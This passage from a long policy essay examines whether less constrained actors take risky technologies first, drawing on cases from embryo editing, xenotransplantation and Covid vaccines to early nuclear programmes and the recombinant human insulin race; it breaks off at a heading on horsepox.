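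Zhang's patient also seemed healthy, with about 2% to 9% faulty DNA in the tissues the team tested. But the parents declined further routine testing, so doctors learned little about whether the level rose as the boy grew. The Newcastle programme includes follow-up of the children. Britain's caution delayed births by several years and may have left some women without healthy children of their own, but it produced far better evidence about whether the method works.

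### Edited embryos

He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who made the first babies from edited embryos, did the work in China, even though Chinese guidelines prohibited it. In November 2018, he announced that he had edited a gene in twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. An international summit in 2015 had called such a step irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus", according to a post from BMJ. A Chinese court later found that He's team had forged ethical review documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

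More experienced groups could have attempted what He Jiankui did. A team in Oregon had edited human embryos in the laboratory in 2017 without starting a pregnancy. His case therefore fits the selection claim better than the capability account. Regulatory arbitrage played little part, since he evaded his own country's rules through secrecy and false papers. American doctors in the 1940s also worked in their own country when they secretly gave patients radioactive substances.

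Several companies now want to edit embryos, and some have considered doing so offshore. For about a decade, the US Congress has used a rider on spending bills to stop the FDA from considering any trial that involves starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Companies can't overcome this by producing better safety data, so they have an unusually strong reason to look elsewhere.

Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was seeking to create a baby from an edited embryo. It had raised $30 million, and its backers included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to The Independent, the company was considering running tests in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. One of the reporters told KQED that executives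 had privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Preventive says it aims to find out whether editing can be safe.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that a co-founder of another company, Bootstrap Bio, discussed running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade.

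Other entrepreneurs have said they will stay in the United States. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded, planned to test its methods in mice, monkeys and human cells before embryos and hoped to win over regulators. The company closed after a dispute between its founders, and in March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight.

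A company that pledges to stay in one country can still look for weaker rules within it. Tie has suggested using state "right to try" laws, which give patients access to some unapproved treatments, to get around the federal restrictions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* also reports that Tie's former co-founder blamed their split on a company Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie called it a matter of corporate governance. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, and having a Cayman company is not evidence of a plan to treat patients there. Tie's September 2026 opinion piece in the journal *Trends in Genetics* drew renewed scrutiny to the subject.

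In mid-2026 a team from Columbia University and its collaborators reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to alter two genes in human embryos fairly efficiently. They still called clinical use "premature" in their paper, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. One remaining problem is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the edit and others do not. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they may miss a mistake in the rest. The company Nucleus Genomics will pay for the next stage of the work because the federal government does not fund research on human embryos, Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times. Similarly, Cook-Deegan describes how private clinics continued research on in vitro fertilisation after federal funding stopped in 1980, which left the government with little ability to influence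 it.

The medical need for embryo editing is small, since most couples can avoid passing on a disease by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that it could help with fewer than a dozen US births a year. The three professional societies have called for a ten-year moratorium (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

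No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so permissive countries and wealthy investors have not been enough so far. Mosaicism is probably one reason, and He's prison sentence may be another. Some constraints also apply across borders. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

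If a company working in the Emirates or Honduras succeeds while equally able ones are waiting for American approval, that will be strong evidence for selection, because the constraints on each company are already on record.

### First uses with a regulator's permission

In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into David Bennett, who was dying and did not qualify for a human one. The FDA had authorised the operation under its rules for patients with no other option. Bennett lived for two months. American hospitals later transplanted pig kidneys into living patients with the same kind of permission, and in 2025 the FDA allowed formal trials.

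The United States probably led in pig-organ transplants because the genetically modified pigs were there. Bennett's donor pig had ten genetic changes and came from a Virginia company that had worked on such animals for years. A surgeon could not easily take the project to a country with weaker rules, and the FDA offered a legal way to try it in the United States.

But an Indian surgeon, Dhaniram Baruah, had put an unmodified pig's heart into a 32-year-old man in Assam in 1997. The patient died within about a week, and the police arrested Baruah for breaking India's transplant law. Baruah was therefore the first to try the general idea, and the Maryland team was the first to try a version with a realistic chance of working. Counting only attempts like Baruah's gives more evidence for selection, while counting only attempts like the Maryland team's gives more for capability.

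Which countries were first with Covid-19 vaccines also depends on what counts as first. Researchers in both the United States and China gave volunteers the first doses of experimental vaccines on 16 March 2020, so the laxer system had no lead at that stage. The laxer systems approved vaccines earlier. China allowed its armed forces to use one vaccine in June and began giving others to selected workers in July. Russia approved Sputnik V on 11 August, after testing it on only 76 people. Britain waited for the results of a trial with more than 40,000 participants before it authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 16 weeks after Russia's decision.

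Russia's early approval made less practical difference than it might seem, because Moscow opened its mass vaccination campaign on 5 December, only three days before Britain gave its first dose. China used its vaccines much more widely before then. Sinopharm, a state-owned manufacturer, said in November that almost a million people had received its vaccines.

The early vaccines turned out reasonably well. The main trial of Sputnik V reported 92% efficacy against symptomatic illness, compared with 95% for Pfizer's vaccine. However, outside scientists found inconsistencies in the Russian data, and the developers did not release all of it. Sinopharm reported 78% for its main vaccine. Results for the vaccine from Sinovac, another Chinese company, ranged from 51% in Brazil to 84% in Turkey. Hungary used both Eastern and Western vaccines, which allowed a more direct comparison. Researchers there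 estimated in early 2021 that Sputnik V was 86% effective against infection, Pfizer's vaccine 83% and Sinopharm's 69%.

Russia and China approved the vaccines before any of this was known, so the results do not show that skipping the large trials was a sound decision. Skipping them may also have reduced public trust in Russia. By early July 2021 only about an eighth of Russians were fully vaccinated, compared with about half of people in Britain, although Russians had other reasons to distrust their government.

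These approvals fit the selection account, since the governments less answerable to courts, parliaments and the press acted first. They also fit the loosened-rules account, because Russia and China would not normally have approved vaccines at that stage, and Britain also used an emergency procedure and reviewed data as they arrived.

### How much activity really moves

It is hard to measure how often researchers go abroad to escape review, because trial registries record where a study takes place but not whether another country refused it first.

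Medical research as a whole has become more international. The US health department's inspector general found that 80% of the applications for new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2008 included data from foreign trials, and that 78% of the participants were at foreign sites. The FDA had inspected only 0.7% of those sites, compared with 1.9% of domestic ones. But Western Europe had more of the foreign sites and participants than any other region, so these figures are not mainly evidence that research moved to countries with weaker rules.

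More recent figures show a shift towards China. The data company GlobalData counted more than 7,100 trials there in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the United States. A report for the European drug industry found that Europe's share of commercial trials had fallen from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023.

Speed and cost seem to be important reasons why companies choose a country for first-in-human trials. Australia lets most of these trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the national regulator, which does not usually review the data. Small companies can also claim back 43.5% of eligible research spending. In China, hospitals can approve some early studies of cell and gene therapies themselves, so companies can get results from patients before they apply to the national regulator. Both countries offer faster access to patients, but a faster review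 is not necessarily worse, since it may simply avoid duplication.

Countries with strict rules also host dangerous first trials. In 2006 the German company TeGenero tested an antibody, TGN1412, on healthy volunteers in London with the British regulator's approval. All six men who received it suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. TeGenero became insolvent within months, leaving the victims to seek compensation from its insurers and the company that had run the trial. The danger came more from a drug that behaved differently in people than in monkeys, and from a firm with few assets, than from weak rules.

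Some clinics don't need to move because enforcement is weak at home. In 2016 Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler found 351 American businesses selling stem cell treatments directly to patients at 570 clinics, mostly without FDA approval. Cook-Deegan, however, describes a case in which researchers mostly followed the rules. No scientist is known to have broken the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and of the three suspected breaches of the federal guidelines that followed, only Cline's was deliberate.

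Economists have studied relocation much more thoroughly in polluting industries. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive dirty production to countries with lax ones. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Binyam Demena and Sylvanus Afesorgbor combined 1,006 estimates from 65 studies of how foreign investment affects emissions in the country that receives it. The average effect was close to zero, and after they allowed for differences between the studies, foreign investment appeared to reduce emissions slightly. This is only indirect evidence, since most foreign investment isn't made to escape environmental rules. In a 2017 review of the effects of regulation itself, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules somewhat reduce trade, jobs and new plants in polluting industries, but that these effects are small compared with the effects of other factors,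 such as transport costs and access to skilled workers.

Some effects are much larger than the average. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor estimated in 2008 that rising pollution costs had substantially increased American imports from Canada and Mexico in the industries where those costs rose most. When the United States cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, recyclers sent many more used car batteries to Mexico. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found in 2022 that more babies were then born underweight near Mexican recycling plants.

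Battery recycling moved because old batteries are cheap to transport and Mexico already had plants that could process them. Many medical procedures are even easier to move, since a small team can fly to a clinic with its equipment or send an embryo in a flask. We therefore can't reliably predict what a fertility doctor might do from how the average polluting factory behaves.

Most researchers and companies seem to stay and accept the rules, but a first use requires only one exception. Suppose 50 teams can carry out a procedure that their own countries forbid, and each independently has a 2% chance of going abroad to do it. On average only one team will go, which would hardly show up in statistics on where research takes place, but the chance that at least one goes is 64%.

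## Suspending the rules in secret: early nuclear programmes

Building the first atomic bomb required large-scale industry. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the direct workforce of the American bomb project at more than 125,000 at its peak. One site, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used about 1% of the country's electricity. The United States, which had the greatest industrial capacity of any state, was the first to build the bomb and is the only one to have used it in war. It was also a democracy, which makes this a hard case for the claim that the least constrained actors deploy risky technologies first.

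Nazi Germany had fewer scruples and an early start. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the German army was paying for research on it within a year. But by early 1942 the army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never built a working reactor. Britain was willing too. The government's Maud Committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but Britain could not spare the factories, and in 1943 it merged its effort into the American project. Among these three states, capability explains better than constraint why the United States built the bomb first.

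However, the United States did not build the bomb under a democracy's normal constraints. Congress paid for it without a debate, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Harry Truman first heard a full account of the project on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president. The case therefore also fits the loosened-rules account well.

### The attempt to keep fission quiet

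Before any government took charge, physicists tried to restrain themselves. Weart reconstructed the story from letters, cables and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris. He wrote that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and so might extremely dangerous bombs. He suggested that perhaps physicists should stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his American colleagues agreed on anything.

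No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi and Szilard, working at Columbia University, had just found the same thing. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong and a bomb unlikely, but he agreed to delay publication because most of the colleagues debating it with him wanted to.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Joliot first replied that the idea was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then replied that he would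 publish.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German physicists sent two separate letters to their own authorities. According to Weart, the French results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

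One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the basic model of the unilateralist's curse. Joliot had serious reasons for refusing. He believed in open science, thought nuclear power stations would come much sooner than bombs, and needed to publish first to raise money for the power stations. He also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting.

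Joliot was also partly misinformed. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so he thought the secret was out. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives a slightly different reason, a letter that an American journal had printed before everyone joined the agreement. Either way, better communication might have changed his answer, though it might also have made no difference, because Fermi was eager to publish and the head of Fermi's department thought secrecy was hopeless.

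Secrecy worked better in 1940 than it had in 1939. That spring, Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. In June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He did not need every physicist to agree, because nearly all of them published through a few editors.

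Secrecy kept a useful number from the Germans, but it also showed a Soviet physicist that fission research was important. In 1942 Georgii Flerov looked for new work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. The New York Review of Books' 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* notes that the letter may not have been decisive, since Soviet spies had already obtained the Maud report.

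### Chicago, the atmosphere and Trinity

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, had planned to build the first reactor in a forest about 25 miles from the city. When a strike delayed construction there in October 1942, Fermi proposed building it in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium, in a city of more than three million people. The university's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes Compton's reason for not asking the university's president for permission: "the only answer he could have given would have been—no". Compton thought this answer would have been wrong and that the president could not judge the danger.

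Compton also did not tell General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, or the committee supervising it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes their alarm when they found out. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days checking the plan and decided that it posed little danger. The reactor had control rods but no radiation shielding or cooling system, according to the National Park Service. It ran safely on 2 December; Fermi's calculations were sound, and it produced very little power. But Compton had avoided an outside decision in order to save only a few weeks, since the forest site would have been ready around the end of the year. The project soon moved its reactor work there because it considered further experiments too dangerous for a large city.

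The possible harm from the bomb test was much greater. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe estimated that this was extremely unlikely. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental proof.

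The argument for safety compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature the bomb could produce, the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues deliberately assumed a high rate of fusion and still found that the losses were larger. They described this in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. Physicists at Oak Ridge began measuring the reactions in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

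Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that this number came from a real calculation, because the 1946 report contains no probability. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. It would still be a remarkable limit on acceptable risk, since with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

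Compton took the danger seriously. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to risking human survival. But a few physicists and officials decided what risk was acceptable for everyone, without the public knowing that there was a decision to make.

On 16 July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Almost half a million people lived within 150 miles, the nearest about 12 miles away. The army had prepared for an evacuation but did not warn or move anyone, and it explained the flash as an accident at an ammunition store. Investigators for the US Centers for Disease Control later found that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed. Nearby families drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from local cows. Researchers at the National Cancer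 Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, though the uncertainty is large. Congress did not extend its compensation scheme to these New Mexicans until 2025.

Most of the scientists had accepted secrecy because they feared a German bomb, but by then that danger had passed. Germany had surrendered in May, and Allied investigators had known since late 1944 that it was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned this. The war with Japan was still a powerful reason to continue. Some 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless certain conditions were met, but Groves held it back and it did not reach Truman in time. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people.

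### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial burst at the Los Alamos laboratory and a chemist, Don Mastick, swallowed some plutonium. Doctors could not estimate how much remained in his body from his urine and faeces because they did not know how fast people excrete the metal. To find out, the project's medical staff decided to inject known amounts into hospital patients.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton set up in 1994, found that doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. Eleven were at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge. None of them could benefit from the injections. Investigators in 1974 found the charts of 16 of the patients, and 15 of those charts contained no record of consent.

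The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker in his early fifties who was in hospital after a car accident but otherwise apparently healthy. He received about 4.7 micrograms of plutonium. Within weeks, Los Alamos was limiting its own employees to 1 microgram in the body. Albert Stevens, a house painter in California, received a particularly radioactive mixture because his doctors thought he was dying of stomach cancer. He actually had an ulcer, and he lived for more than 20 years before dying of heart disease. A later estimate put his total dose at about 64 sieverts. The sievert measures radiation by its likely harm, and the usual limit for nuclear workers is now an average of 0.02 sieverts a year.

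The doctors did consider the risk of immediate illness, but they expected none, and apparently none occurred. The Chicago doctors gave their largest doses to patients who were too ill to live long enough to develop cancer from the plutonium. ACHRE could not establish that it had physically harmed anyone, and found that the results still help to protect nuclear workers. The committee nevertheless judged the experiments unethical, because the doctors had deceived sick people and used them for others' benefit.

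War explains only part of this, because doctors gave 15 of the 18 injections after Japan had surrendered. Experimenting on patients without their knowledge was also fairly common in American hospitals at the time, so the project did not have to suspend a strict rule.

Secrecy had a larger effect afterwards. In early 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor, advised against declassifying a report on the injections because he feared "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. ACHRE concluded that the commission had kept the experiments secret for those reasons and not for national security. The same fear led the commission's general manager to require, in April 1947, that experimental treatments have some prospect of helping the patient and that two doctors certify the patient's consent in writing. Elmer Allen, the only patient whose chart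 recorded consent, received his injection three months later. Even he was probably not told that the experiment could not help him.

### The followers: Mayak and Windscale

The Soviet Union and Britain built their plutonium plants under similar pressure to catch up. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima and put Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* reports that hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, worked in the programme by the late 1940s. Many were prisoners, who mined uranium and built the first production reactor at Mayak, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

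In the early years, workers at Mayak's worst-affected plants received an average of about 1 sievert a year, some 50 times today's limit. Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drank and watered their animals. Officials did not tell the villagers why doctors had started to examine them or why some villages had to move. On 29 September 1957 a tank of waste exploded at the site. The government evacuated about 10,700 people, some more than a year later, and did not admit to the accident until 1989.

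Eleven days after the explosion, staff at Windscale in north-west England found that one of their two reactors was on fire. Britain had at first been fairly careful. It had rejected a water-cooled design like the American one, partly because losing the cooling water could have caused a disaster, and it could not find a remote enough site with enough water. Air cooling avoided that danger but meant that air could feed a fire. By 1957 the managers were also using the reactor to make tritium for a British hydrogen bomb, which the government wanted to test before an international ban.

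The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on filters for the reactors' chimneys, which other engineers thought a waste of money. The filters caught some of the radioactive material from the fire. Within days the authorities stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms, and they eventually extended the ban to about 500 square kilometres. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published a summary of the official inquiry but suppressed the full report because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. A later estimate is that the fire caused about 240 cancers.

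| Release | Amount, in curies | People exposed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, United States, mostly 1944–47 | About 700,000 of iodine-131 | Farming families downwind, whose children received the highest thyroid doses | 1986 |
| Techa River, 1949–56 | About 2.7 million of mixed waste | About 30,000 in riverside villages, with an average bone marrow dose of about 0.4 gray | Around 1990 |
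| Mayak explosion, 1957 | About 2 million beyond the site | About 270,000 living on contaminated land | Rumours from 1976, official admission in 1989 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | Between 20,000 and 50,000 of iodine-131 | Mainly people in north-west England, with child thyroid doses of up to about 0.16 gray | Within days, but the full report in 1988 |

A curie measures radioactivity, and a gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body. A single whole-body dose of about 4 gray kills roughly half of people who get no treatment. Amounts of different radioactive materials are not directly comparable, but Hanford and Windscale both released iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Hanford, the main American plutonium plant, secretly released more than ten times as much of it during normal operation as the Windscale fire did. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released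 about 8,000 more curies in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

The American programme that preceded Mayak also took risks with people living nearby, as did the British one. Soviet workers and villagers fared much worse, as one would expect where people could not complain, sue or vote. Accountability made the clearest difference after an accident. British families learned within days to stop drinking the milk, while most people around Mayak waited three decades for an explanation.

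### Who lived near the tests

Fallout from the Trinity test worried Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor. Five days after the test, he advised Groves to hold any similar test where nobody lived within about 150 miles. The United States held its next tests in the Marshall Islands, after moving 167 people off Bikini Atoll in March 1946.

| Place and testing state | Tests | Who bore the risk | What say they had |
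|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, United States | 67, 1946–58 | About 240 islanders evacuated after the Bravo test of 1954, with doses of up to about 1.9 gray | Ruled by the United States as a UN trust territory; their 1954 petition to the UN did not stop the tests |
| Kazakhstan, Soviet Union | 456, 1949–89 | More than a million people, by the Kazakh government's count | None until mass protests in 1989 |
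| Australia, Britain | 12 major tests, 1952–57 | Aboriginal people in and around the desert ranges, and servicemen | Australia's prime minister agreed to the first test without consulting his cabinet |
| Algeria, France | 17, 1960–66 | Saharan villagers and nomads, workers and soldiers | The first tests took place during the war of independence; the 1962 peace agreement let France continue |

On 1 March 1954 the Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. The Americans had not evacuated Rongelap Atoll beforehand. Its people waited about two days for rescue while fallout settled on their skin, food and water. Many developed burns and lost their hair. The fallout also sickened all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The islanders returned in 1957 after the Americans assured them the atoll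 was safe, but left again in 1985 because they no longer believed it was safe.

Soviet officials gave the villages around the Kazakh site no warning of the first test in 1949. They expected wide fallout from the hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 and evacuated many people, but only at the last minute. In Australia, officials assigned one patrol officer, and later two, to find and warn Aboriginal people across a huge area of desert. In May 1957 soldiers found a family of four camping beside a bomb crater at Maralinga. France's underground test in Algeria on 1 May 1962 leaked through the side of a mountain. The leak forced two French ministers who had come to watch to flee, and exposed about 100 people to more than 0.05 sieverts.

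Three of these four states were democracies, but their elections did little for people who could not vote in them. The Marshallese, for example, could petition the United Nations but could not vote out an American president.

Voting gave only limited protection even to Americans. In *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, Reines considered whether tests inside the United States were feasible, given their possible effects on "American lives, well-being, and property". The government opened a site in Nevada in 1951 and exploded about 100 bombs above ground there. It tried to avoid firing when the wind blew towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles, so the fallout often drifted over thinly populated parts of Utah. However, it kept testing its largest bombs in the Pacific.

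In Kazakhstan, protest became possible only as Soviet rule weakened. A movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov formed in February 1989 after a leak from an underground test. The last explosion at the test site came that October, and Kazakhstan's president closed the site in 1991.

### Which governments seek the bomb, and which get it

Five of the first seven states to build nuclear weapons were democracies: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The other two were the Soviet Union and China. This count leaves out states that tried and failed, so it does not show that democracies want the bomb more than other states do.

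Most early statistical studies found that a country's type of government made little difference to whether it sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that those studies had treated all dictatorships alike. A party or a group of generals can restrain some dictators, but in a personalist dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq or Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, one person controls appointments and policy. Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes were considerably more likely than others to pursue the bomb.

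They offer two reasons. Personalist rulers face fewer people who can stop them, which supports the selection claim. They also have more to gain, because they fear being overthrown and see the bomb as protection. Both reasons apply to the same regimes, so we can't tell from the finding how much is due to weak constraint. Leaders' own beliefs may matter too. In a 2024 study, Yukawa found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though people who study in the West may also differ in other ways.

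The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). By his count, all seven states that started one before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames poor management for the later failures and delays. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate for years and report failures honestly. Rulers who have weakened their country's institutions tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines and promote loyal people over competent ones, which drives good scientists to leave or hide problems.

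Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, thinks this puts too much weight on interference. In *Unclear Physics* (2016) she argues that both rulers had damaged the institutions they needed to supervise their scientists, so for long periods they hardly knew what the scientists were doing. Iraq still had capable engineers and made real progress after a reorganisation in the late 1980s, until the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. Libya spent some three decades on its programme and gave it up in 2003, with many of its imported centrifuge parts still in their boxes.

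Others point to outside obstacles. International inspections and export controls became much stricter after 1970, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so the later projects had a harder task whoever ran them. With only 17 projects to compare, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

Two personalist regimes also succeeded. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after decades of work. Stalin's Soviet Union took only four years from the start of its crash programme, helped by spies and by knowing that a bomb would work. The New York Review of Books gives another reason, which fits Hymans's argument. The regime tolerated more independent judgement where it needed results. Beria had a list of leading scientists to arrest if the test failed, but he left scientific policy to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and the regime protected physics from the ideological attacks that ruined Soviet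 genetics.

Governments that are more willing to start a bomb programme can therefore be less able to complete one. If 30% of personalist rulers started a programme and 30% of those programmes succeeded, while 10% of other governments started one and 90% of those succeeded, each kind of government would have a 9% chance of getting the bomb. A ruler whom nobody dares to contradict can start a dangerous project easily, but may not hear that it is failing. This lack of honest feedback should slow a reckless actor most when the work needs a large organisation, and much less when a few competent people can do it alone.

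## Working outside the reach of the rules: dual-use biology

A few competent people can do much of modern biology in an ordinary laboratory. Some of this work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Research on how a flu virus spreads, for example, may help vaccine makers but could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

Governments have often controlled dual-use research through conditions on public grants, duties on the institutions that receive them, or lists of dangerous organisms. An actor who takes no public money, or works on an unlisted organism, may therefore break no rule by going ahead. Unlike regulatory arbitrage, this doesn't require moving or restructuring anything, and it may not be deliberate.

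Any American laboratory, public or private, must register with the federal government before it can hold certain listed pathogens and toxins, and breaking this rule can be a crime. But the broader rules on risky experiments have mostly depended on who funded the work.

### The race for human insulin

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research at institutions that took its money. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private companies but never passed a law. Government lawyers who discussed the problem agreed that the president could not extend them by executive order without a statute.

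At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Three American teams were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third worked for Genentech, a start-up that the UCSF biologist Herbert Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson. The company had twelve employees, according to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*.

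Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, compared the three teams. The university teams copied natural genes, which could also teach them how genes work. They could do this with rat genes under fairly demanding precautions, but human genes required the highest level of containment, available at very few sites, mostly military. Genentech's team built its gene chemically, and because the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, it could work in a leased warehouse.

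The UCSF team broke the guidelines early in 1977 by using carrier DNA that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Rutter halted the work when he learned of this, and the team repeated it with certified material but did not mention the first attempt when it announced its success in May. Stern notes that people at the time thought it might have been an honest mistake. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the team had finished so quickly, while a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments.

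In 1978 both university teams had to go abroad to work with human genes. Axel Ullrich of UCSF went to a facility in France run by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Gilbert's group got a month at Porton Down, a British military laboratory. Contamination ruined both efforts. Meanwhile, Genentech's team had produced human insulin on 24 August.

Genentech's freedom from the guidelines came more from its choice of method than from its private funding. By that summer Eli Lilly was paying for the UCSF work and another start-up, Biogen, was paying for Harvard's, yet both teams still had to follow the guidelines. And Boyer's university laboratory had done some of Genentech's early work.

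Stern lists avoiding regulation as one reason for that choice, but the method had other advantages. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist working with Genentech, had cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. His team had used the method to produce a simpler human hormone in August 1977, after NIH refused to fund the project. The universities could have tried synthesis too, but biologists found it less interesting; Rutter called it "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge".

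Without the guidelines, Gilbert's group could have started on human genes at home and tried again after the contamination. Stern thinks the group might have finished around the same time as Genentech if the work in England had gone well. But unlike Genentech, it had no reliable way to recover the insulin from the bacteria. Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if his work in France had succeeded. The rules probably widened Genentech's lead, but the company's method and its focus on one product account for most of its commercial success.

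American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. The rules had gaps in manufacturing too. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that work on the product began before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production. No disaster followed, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as scientists came to think the original fears were exaggerated. Genentech benefited from being outside a rule that was probably too strict, so its success is poor evidence that the less constrained actor was the reckless one.

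### Horsepox

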